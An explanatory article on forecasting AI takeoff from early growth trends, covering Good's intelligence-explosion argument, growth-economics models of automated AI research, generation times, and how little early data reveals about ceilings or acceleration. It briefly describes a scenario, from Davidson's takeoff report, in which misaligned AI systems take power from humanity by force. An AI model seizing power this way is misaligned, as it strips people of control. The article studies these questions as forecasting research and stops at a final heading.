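# Forecasting the scale of change after superhuman AI from early growth trends

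## What early trends are being asked to predict

To forecast the progress of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), researchers usually measure some property of AI systems year after year, find that it grows fairly regularly, and extend the curve. One widely used measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. The length of a task is the time a skilled human takes to do it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the evaluation group METR in which the time horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. If the faster pace holds, AI systems will handle projects of several months by the middle of 2028.

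That extrapolation goes only as far as work people already do. AI would be superhuman if it outperformed the best human experts, either in a named field or across nearly all cognitive work. How much can a trend measured before that point show about how fast AI improves afterward, how far it goes, and how much the world changes as a result? Forecasters call the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it "takeoff". For AI across nearly all cognitive work, all their measurements come from before takeoff.

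### Good's argument

The idea that progress might change pace once AI passes humans is much older than the trends. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

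Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument implicitly relies on repetition, with each machine building a more able designer than itself. Good gave a reason to expect improvement at every step, but he didn't say how large the improvements would be, and their size matters a great deal. If the first successor beats its maker by 10 points on some scale, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on, every machine is better than the one before, yet none is ever more than 20 points better than the original machine. If the gains hold steady or grow, no such limit applies. The time each round takes also matters, since improvements that each take ten years would hardly be an explosion.

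Good did not claim to know what later machines would be like, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But in one of the passages collected at organism.earth, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his sense of timing but not against his argument, because the argument contains no date.

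Current writers use "intelligence explosion" a little differently, usually to mean a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Chan and colleagues describe years of advances compressed into months or less. On this definition, AI only has to become good enough at AI research, even if it doesn't beat people at everything. Much of the recent debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which progress comes from better algorithms and data alone while computing hardware stays fixed. A developer can use improved software in the next round of research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

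### Speed, ceiling and effect

An intelligence explosion in this sense refers to how fast capability grows. Forecasts of one often also include unstated predictions about the level at which growth will stop and how much the world will change as a result.

Faster early growth does not guarantee a higher ceiling, as a hypothetical case shows. One lab's systems double in capability every month for five months, then stop improving permanently at 32 times their starting level. A slower lab's systems start at the same level and double every two years for forty years, reaching about a million times that level. After five months the slower lab's systems have improved by only about 16 per cent. They catch up after ten years, and by year forty they are more than 30,000 times as capable as the faster lab's.

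Neither lab's curve determines how much that lab changes society. The fast lab might sell its systems to every hospital and factory while the slow lab spends a decade waiting for a licence. Progress can also have large effects when the curve is unremarkable. Ord considers AI research that runs ten times faster along the same path human researchers would have followed. The curve keeps its shape, but society gets a decade's worth of progress every year, and Ord thinks that alone would bring many of the dangers people associate with an explosion.

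AI self-improvement could stall far below the limits of intelligence itself, although Ord notes that discussions of it sometimes tacitly assume otherwise. Training data might run out for some skills, or the best possible neural network might fall well short of the best possible use of the same computers. The same early trend is compatible with any of these stopping points, which would result in very different AI.

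### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

The *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which Tom Davidson wrote while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff concerns how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and surpass human intelligence. Impact takeoff concerns how quickly they go from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one. Davidson took a significant economic effect to mean adding about $5 trillion a year to world output, and a transformative effect to mean a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, for instance through a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth.

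Davidson expects a fast capability takeoff to make a fast impact takeoff more likely, but he describes how either could happen without the other. Regulation and safety concerns could keep very capable systems out of the economy, and if those barriers gave way gradually over several decades, the impact would be slow however quickly the capability had arrived. Even after a slow capability takeoff, nearly all the impact could come at once if rules held AI's economic effect close to zero until misaligned systems, ones that pursue goals their makers did not intend, took power from humanity by force.

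Davidson also put rough numbers on the difference in the post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. AI might take about three years to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to automate all of them. A task counts as automatable if automating it would be profitable and an organisation could make the switch within a year. Actual deployment, from 20 per cent of economic tasks to more than 95 per cent, might take about ten years if the systems are aligned. Davidson said he was not confident in this. The three years cover only the approach to human level. His best guess was that going from there to AI that very significantly surpasses people at practically every cognitive task would take less than a year, mainly because so much AI labour would by then be available for AI research.

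Davidson thought impact was probably the more important of the two questions, and the harder to forecast because more factors influence it. Dangerous capabilities could also exist for a long time before they showed up in output statistics, so normal economic growth is weak evidence that capabilities have stopped improving.

### The shapes of growth

Disagreements about speed are often disagreements about the shape of the growth curve. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each time, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself keeps rising, so the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme kind of super-exponential growth that goes to infinity at a finite date. It is the best-known case of what Ord calls singular growth. A logistic curve is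 S-shaped, looking exponential at first and then levelling off at a ceiling. In the equations, the shape a feedback loop produces depends on how strongly the pace of improvement responds to the level already reached.

Every row in the table starts at 1. Each round, the linear row gains 1 and the exponential row doubles. The super-exponential row doubles, then triples, then quadruples, and so on. The hyperbolic row would reach infinity at round 10, and the logistic row has a ceiling of 100.

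| Growth | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 6 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Super-exponential | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 5,040 | 3,628,800 | 39,916,800 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 2.5 | 10 | infinite |
| Logistic | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 39 | 84 | 91 |

At round 3 the exponential and logistic rows are about 6 per cent apart, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide, but at round 10 they differ by a factor of eleven. The hyperbolic row trails even the linear row until round 9, then exceeds every other row at round 10.

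A hyperbola can be useful even if no real quantity ever becomes infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes one will. People who use hyperbolic models typically expect them to stop matching reality before the critical date, and claim only that the curve could fit a substantial part of the path better than an exponential would.

### What the curves measure

Forecasters also need a quantity to track, and "capability" has no agreed unit. Many use effective compute instead, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. In his summary report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson supposes that one arithmetic operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. A developer who switched to the 2025 software and ran a hundred times as many operations would have a thousand times the effective compute, a gain of three orders of magnitude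 (factors of ten).

The unit let Davidson treat takeoff as a distance that AI developers cross at some speed. His best guess was that going from AI that can perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four orders of magnitude, though he found anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. Rising human investment alone would add about half an order of magnitude a year, so the transition would take about eight years. In a fuller simulation, where AI also speeds up the research, his best-guess settings gave about five years, and the median over many runs with varied settings was about three.

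However, effective compute is an input to AI development, and a smooth rise in it does not guarantee a matching rise in what AI can do. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make a system good at every kind of intellectual task. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may plateau on tasks where no such check exists.

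### Deep uncertainty

Davidson's estimates, adjusted by hand for the limits of his model, gave a 10 per cent chance that AI's move from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks would take less than about four months and a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than twenty years. The range is wide, but it still assumes that scaling up and refining existing methods is enough to reach human-level AI. Someone who thinks AI still needs an undiscovered scientific idea has no reason to adopt these percentages.

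Planners call the wider problem deep uncertainty, meaning that people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, adds disagreement over how to value the possible outcomes. More data may narrow a forecast within one model but do little to settle which model to use. Davidson described his own probabilities as still "massively in flux" and thought he would probably come to see them as unreasonable, even given what he knew when he wrote them.

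### Why the question has become pressing

Good wrote about machines that nobody knew how to build. By 2026 AI companies were using AI for a large part of their own research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in June that AI systems had written more than 80 per cent of its approved code in May. In September Chan and colleagues published their assessment of where this could lead. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, covered the assessment and focused partly on who wrote it. The authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Davidson is also an author, so the paper is not fully independent support for his earlier work.

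Chan and colleagues argue that AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests this could trigger an intelligence explosion. In their worked example, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The example assumes that estimates drawn from past research continue to hold and that nothing else gets in the way. Progress may be slower because new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more.

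They nevertheless urge governments to prepare now by requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, developing ways to slow or constrain the process, and getting institutions ready for the consequences. They base this more on the stakes than on any settled view of how likely an explosion is. An explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, so measures begun after it started could come too late.

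Nearly all the evidence they weigh is about speed. They are more tentative about the effect, and allow that even generally superhuman AI might not accelerate technology much, because experiments, specialised supply chains and regulation take time. They write that AI progress must eventually meet computational and physical limits, but they don't estimate the ceiling and say it is uncertain how much is possible before then.

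## What growth equations allow

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion borrow from growth economics, where researchers have long studied how existing knowledge helps people produce more of it. These models restate Good's argument as conditions on a few numbers that researchers can try to measure.

### One exponent, several kinds of growth

Let A stand for the level of AI capability. The simplest model of feedback is

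dA/dt = kA^p

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and the exponent p determines how strongly the speed responds to the level already reached. (Ord writes r for this exponent, but r usually means something else in this literature, and it does below.)

If p is 0, the level of A doesn't affect its speed of growth, so growth is linear. If p is one half, A grows with the square of time. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth. If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and A grows hyperbolically, reaching infinity at a finite date.

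In this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it. When p is one half, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the last. When p is 2, each takes half as long, so if the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1, which is why economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case.

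### Jones's equation and the ratio r

To work out what p might be for AI research, modellers usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how a society produces ideas:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) is normally at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) is above zero if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The exponent on A, 1 − β, is then less than 1, so technology grows slower than exponentially if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones attributed the exponential growth of real technology to exponential growth in the population,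 and with it the supply of researchers.

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If research labour doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^λ, then falls back to its original level once technology has doubled λ/β times. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that when research input and technology both grow exponentially, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of the input, so r can in principle be estimated from historical records.

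The feedback loop appears once AI does the research. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, and hold the stock of computers, C, fixed. The research workforce is L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

which is the simple feedback equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r is above 1. A doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, and the doubled workforce achieves r further doublings before harder ideas cancel its advantage. If r is 1.2, every doubling more than pays for the next one. If r is 0.8, it doesn't.

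*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reasoning to show that Good's "unquestionably" does not follow, because progress slows down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. More generally, progress accelerates only if a 1 per cent rise in software efficiency raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1 per cent, counting every route by which it has that effect. In the equation above, existing software contributes 1 − β directly and λ through the larger workforce, so the threshold is the same.

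Automation could cause a one-off jump in the pace of progress whatever the value of r. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. In the equation, this is a sudden rise in L. The pace immediately rises a lot, and r then determines whether it keeps rising or declines from its new level.

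### A worked example

If λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, r is about 1.39 and each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take about 19 months, at which point the model has a singularity. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last and there is no singularity. The table gives the months needed for a stated number of doublings, assuming the first takes 4.5 months.

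| λ | β | r | 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 14.1 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 15.8 | 21.8 | 25.5 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 30.3 | 90.8 | never |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take a year and a half with the top row's numbers and seven and a half years with the bottom row's, although the two paths reach the second doubling less than two months apart.

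A λ of 1.40 is outside the range that Jones's model normally allows, since doubling the number of researchers would more than double their combined output. One could defend it by arguing that better software makes AI researchers faster or smarter as well as more numerous, but λ would then no longer measure what it measured for human researchers. In the middle row, λ is 1 and β is set to give almost the same r, and the singularity comes about six months later. So r determines whether growth accelerates in this model, but the date of the singularity also depends on the gap between λ and β.

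### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

With dA/dt = kA^p, any growth that beats an exponential also reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a quirk of using powers of A. He replaces kA^p with a general function f(A), which has to stay positive so that A keeps rising. The time needed for a small gain in A is the size of the gain divided by f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

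∫ dA / f(A)

A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the total is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

The function f(A) = A log A gives super-exponential growth, since the percentage growth rate, log A, rises without limit, but it fails the test because the integral is infinite. The solution is a double exponential, in which log A grows exponentially. Starting from 10, A is about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and more than 10^20 after three, but it is finite at every date. AI research might follow such an equation if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for a similar reason, and because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

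Only a narrow band of functions lies between exponential and singular growth, and almost any extra difficulty in finding ideas could move AI research outside that band. Raising log A to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. Ord says he would treat this point as a footnote if these equations were right about time, but he thinks they are not.

### Generation time

The equations so far assume that AI improves continuously. In practice, developers have to design and train each AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one full round of this takes.

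In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which the doubling time shrinks. Suppose AI takes over the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the AI runs on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and the model reaches infinite speed after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speeds need not double each generation to reach infinity in a finite time. They can rise with the square of the number of generations, though a rise in direct proportion is too slow. As Ord notes, Solomonoff's example leaves out the growing amounts of labour and capital that faster chips have required, the time it takes to set up new production methods, and the physical limits on chip speed.

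The singularity in Solomonoff's example depends on the rounds getting shorter. If every round took two years, only a finite number could happen before any given date, and each would add a finite amount, so the total would be finite however large the growth per round. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, say a week.

Ord states as a theorem that when improvement comes in rounds, growth is singular if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If round n lasts 1/n years, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit. If round n instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, then A reaches infinity at a finite date, because the lengths have a finite total and the gains do not.

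The theorem makes a large difference to the example with λ = 1.40. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every three months, and its makers improve it at a pace set by the previous generation. The continuous equation puts A at about 1,900 times its starting level after 18 months, a month before the singularity. The stepwise version puts it at about 18 times, and does not reach 1,900 times until roughly month 30. The stepwise version has no singularity, but its growth is still super-exponential, since the first new generation is 40 per cent better than its predecessor and the tenth is about five times better. Doubling times also still shrink towards zero, because successive generations contain more and more doublings.

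A central question is therefore how far generation times could fall. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have made training more efficient, so successive generations might train faster and faster, and they think this could let progress continue to accelerate. Ord expects these gains to reach a limit. Some improvement loops are very short. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at research. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the technology that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades.

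If generation times have a floor and each round multiplies A by the same factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases. At first A grows exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall towards machine speed and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their floor, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper than before. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Ord finds the constant factor plausible but doesn't derive it, and if each round instead added a constant amount, growth in the steep phase would be linear. Every measurement taken before AI did much of the research comes from the human-paced phase. The pace of the steep phase depends on how short a round can get, which nobody has been able to observe yet.

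### How many researchers can work at once

A constant λ also implies that research can be parallelized without limit. Doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor however large the workforce already is, so enough researchers could make any advance in an arbitrarily short time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Some of the calculations in training an AI model must likewise wait for earlier ones.

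He proposes a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time, which rises as people invent better ways to divide and coordinate work, such as software that manages teams of AI agents. If the ceiling rises as fast as the workforce, the standard result holds, and r above 1 leads to an explosion. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

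Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back human research more than this ceiling has. If so, we can learn little about the ceiling from data on human research. In his model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one. AI researchers may be far easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this easier coordination to give a large one-time boost, and says hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling would rise afterwards.

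### Several loops at once

Growth can still accelerate with an r below 1 for software if other feedback loops reinforce the software loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one makes research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

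Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the speed of software progress by 0.8 per cent, and that the same is true of chips. Each field alone would then grow at a falling percentage rate. Suppose also that a 1 per cent improvement in either field raises the speed of progress in the other by 0.3 per cent. When both improve by 1 per cent, the speed of progress in each rises by 1.1 per cent, so their percentage growth rates rise. With many unequal sectors, the calculation uses a matrix of such numbers. The condition for acceleration is that the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies growth, exceeds 1.

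In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research, along with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks in the simulation did not change this result if task automation advanced fast enough. Ord's theorem is a reason not to take a singularity date literally, but growth could still accelerate under this combination, as the model predicts.

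Hardware loops are also slower. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on mathematical work by two of the same economists, puts the chance of sustaining accelerating progress at about 50 per cent for the software loop alone, about 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology and about 80 per cent for the production of more chips. These estimates are judgements, not results derived from the equations. Chip production gets the highest odds even though it depends on building factories, so the loop most likely to accelerate is not necessarily the fastest.

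Links can also weaken a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider software with two necessary components, where AI helps improve only one. If each uses half the computing power, cutting one component's use to almost nothing can at most double overall efficiency. Progress may meet the condition for acceleration for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. A low ceiling on a single component has the same effect. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

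### Efficiency in place of intelligence

The derivation of r changes the meaning of A from capability to efficiency, the amount of AI research labour a given set of computers can supply. This avoids having to measure intelligence, but Ord points out that the result models a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on becoming more intelligent as well as more numerous.

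Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, worries about an error in the other direction. If research depends only on the total quantity of labour, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Likewise, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible and builds a model in which AI research consists of many tasks, all of which are needed. In this model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

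Each has its own version of r:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

When the technology level rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ per cent. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. A software intelligence explosion requires both returns to exceed 1.

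If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks left to humans limit total research capacity. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise that capacity about sixfold at most, and on 90 per cent of the tasks about 370-fold. If only capability improves quickly, AI can attempt more tasks, but the fixed stock of computers has to be divided among them, leaving less computing power for each.

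With recent data, Tadepalli's model gives capability returns of 3.45 and efficiency returns of 1.07, with ranges wide enough for either to be below 1. He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published estimates, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because it had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations. But even that finding depends on estimating capability from METR's time horizons, which debatably assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. His model also omits the computing power needed for experiments and training.

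Ord and Tadepalli disagree less than it seems, because the models they discuss start at different stages. The efficiency models Ord discusses start with AI that already does research as well as people do, so further gains in intelligence help but aren't required. Tadepalli's model starts earlier, when some tasks still need humans and more copies of the same system can't do them.

Both leave open what else the AI would be good at. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. They show that the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones, for instance if work in the wider economy needed data that better algorithms don't supply. A measure can also become infinite when the underlying change is modest. In Ord's example, a system's mean time between failures becomes infinite when the system reaches 100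 per cent reliability on a fixed set of tasks.

### Ceilings and parameter values

Any ceiling on growth has to come from outside the equations. Diminishing returns of Jones's kind slow growth but never stop it. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, for example, A eventually grows as roughly the fifth power of time, without limit. To get a plateau, a modeller has to add a term for it. The logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, levels off at K, a value the modeller chooses. Choosing K for AI would require knowledge of chips, training data and learning algorithms that growth theory doesn't contain.

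The exponents have to be measured, and even long records may not be enough to estimate them precisely. Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to American productivity and research effort from 1948 to 2014. The two had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Assuming that more research helps at all, they could estimate r at about 0.25 with reasonable precision. But they estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. They could not statistically rule out that research effort had made no difference.

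Records of AI research are shorter and mostly private. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power AI companies use to run AI systems as researchers. The estimates of software progress they collected range from a 1.5-fold efficiency gain a year, for initial training at small scale, to a tenfold gain a year across the whole development process. Tadepalli compares published estimates of returns to software research. Their central values range from about 0.8 to 4, falling on both sides of the threshold.

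## How much an early stretch of a curve can reveal

Forecasters who can't precisely estimate the exponents in a growth equation can still fit a curve to past measurements and extend it. How well this works depends on what they want to know. Early measurements can show the current growth rate fairly accurately but reveal almost nothing about the ceiling, the level where growth stops. Acceleration is easier to detect than a ceiling, but forecasters often can't detect it until late.

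### Two ceilings

Two logistic curves that start at 1 and grow at nearly the same rate at first will end up a thousandfold apart if one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 1,000,000. In the time a pure exponential takes to double five times and reach 32, the first curve reaches 31.0 and the second 32.0, a gap of 3 per cent. The gap grows to 25 per cent after eight doublings and to a factor of two after ten, when the lower curve is halfway to its ceiling.

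Measurements of AI are much less precise than 3 per cent. For time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that the choice of test tasks alone often makes a result uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat tighter, but in another note METR (2026) sees little point in asking whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best. Averaging more than 500 measurements would shrink a factor-of-two range to 3 per cent, but only if their errors were independent. Even then, growth about 1 per cent slower would account for the whole gap, so the observer would also have to know the growth rate almost exactly.

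Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that the problem affects S-shaped curves in general. They write such a curve as

dy/dt = k H(y) y

where k is the initial growth rate and H(y) is a damping factor that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. While y is small, H is close to 1, so early data reveal k and almost nothing about where H will fall. For a logistic curve with ceiling L, H is 1 − y/L, and three error-free measurements would be enough to calculate L. But that works only if the process really is logistic. Suppose H instead stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half its ceiling and then falls in a straight line. All such curves with the same starting point and growth rate are identical until one of them reaches half its own ceiling. Below that level, even an endless supply of perfect data could not tell the ceilings apart.

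Curves that match early on can easily diverge later when a population has parts that behave differently. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues gave a tenth of the population a different level of immunity and incubation period from the rest. Under two quite different settings, the case counts were the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply. AI progress could have a similar structure if AI improves first at tasks with checkable answers and follows a different course on other tasks.

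People who fit S-curves early also tend to underestimate the ceiling. They often place it at about twice the current level and put the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues cite decades of forecasts that world oil production was about to peak, and a July 2020 paper that predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect strong early damping.

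*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point. But METR's estimates more than doubled between two models released after that date, from about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This counts against the simple logistic curve, though the error ranges are wide enough to leave some doubt.

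Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model that multiplies one S-curve for basic language models by another for their trained reasoning abilities. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. They claimed only that the data could not rule out a slowdown, not that they had shown one. Newer time horizons may not resolve whether progress is slowing, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

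The same difficulty affects the choice between exponential and faster growth. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found that four growth curves fit METR's results about equally well. With exponential growth in time horizons, the average forecast for when AI would reach tasks that take a person 125 years was July 2032. With one form of super-exponential growth, it was December 2029. With a ceiling on growth, AI systems almost never reached even one-month tasks in the forecasts. A METR researcher replied that some of the curves would probably fit badly if the measurements went back to 2019, but all four still fit about equally well when Moss added the older AI models.

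### Detecting acceleration

If progress is accelerating, the evidence builds up as it happens. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how soon an ideal observer could recognise it. In their model, AI research produces improvements one at a time, at random moments. Each improvement multiplies capability A by 1 + h, and improvements arrive at an average rate proportional to A^ε, where ε is λ − β from Jones's equation. Every improvement therefore multiplies the arrival rate by (1 + h)^ε. The natural logarithm of that factor is

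ℓ = ε log(1 + h)

As in the smooth equation, growth is exponential if ε is zero and leads to a singularity if ε is positive, but here the date of the singularity is random.

The observer records the waiting times for the first n improvements and then decides, once, whether the arrival rate was constant or rising. When ℓ is small, the number of improvements needed is

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3)

where z depends on how often the observer may be wrong. For a 5 per cent chance of either kind of mistake, z is 1.645. The formula reflects how evidence accumulates. A single waiting time reveals little, because its standard deviation is as large as its average. But later waiting times differ more and more from what a constant rate would produce, so the strength of the evidence, in standard deviations, grows roughly as ℓ√(n³/12). Setting that equal to z gives the formula.

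Li and colleagues took their illustrative numbers from Chan and colleagues, whose central estimates give an ε of 0.39 and a first doubling of about 4.5 months. If each improvement raises capability by 10 per cent, ℓ is about 0.037. The formula then gives about 29 improvements, and the exact calculation gives 30. On average, the thirtieth improvement arrives after 11.4 months and the singularity after 17.0 months. By the thirtieth improvement, capability has risen about 17-fold and improvements are arriving three times as fast as at the start.

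| Size of each improvement | Number needed, by formula | Number needed, exactly | Expected months to decision | Expected months to singularity | Expected months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 129 | 130 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| 10 per cent | 29 | 30 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 8 | 9 | 17.3 | 19.0 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 3 | 5 | 24.9 | 25.2 | 0.3 |

When each improvement is a doubling, the observer has to wait for a 512-fold gain in capability, and by then progress is more than eleven times as fast as at the start. Smaller improvements allow an earlier decision because the observer sees many more of them in the same time, so their randomness averages out. Nobody knows which row applies. Li and colleagues treat the size of an improvement as a free parameter with no direct empirical counterpart.

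Li and colleagues also chose assumptions that favour the observer, who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows the starting rate. The observer also knows exactly how fast the rate would rise if it were rising, and that any acceleration began with the first improvement. Someone who didn't know the starting rate might need about 1.59 times as many improvements, although they haven't proved this. In the 10 per cent case, that would move the decision to around month 14 of 17. If the increase per improvement is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements would guarantee a useful test. An observer who checked again after every improvement would need a stricter standard to avoid false alarms.

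Real observers see product releases, benchmark scores and company reports, and have to guess which reflect an improvement. They may also have information that the model leaves out, such as how companies divide work between people and AI. The table therefore indicates how hard the statistical problem is under these assumptions, and doesn't predict when anyone would notice an actual explosion.

### Time remaining

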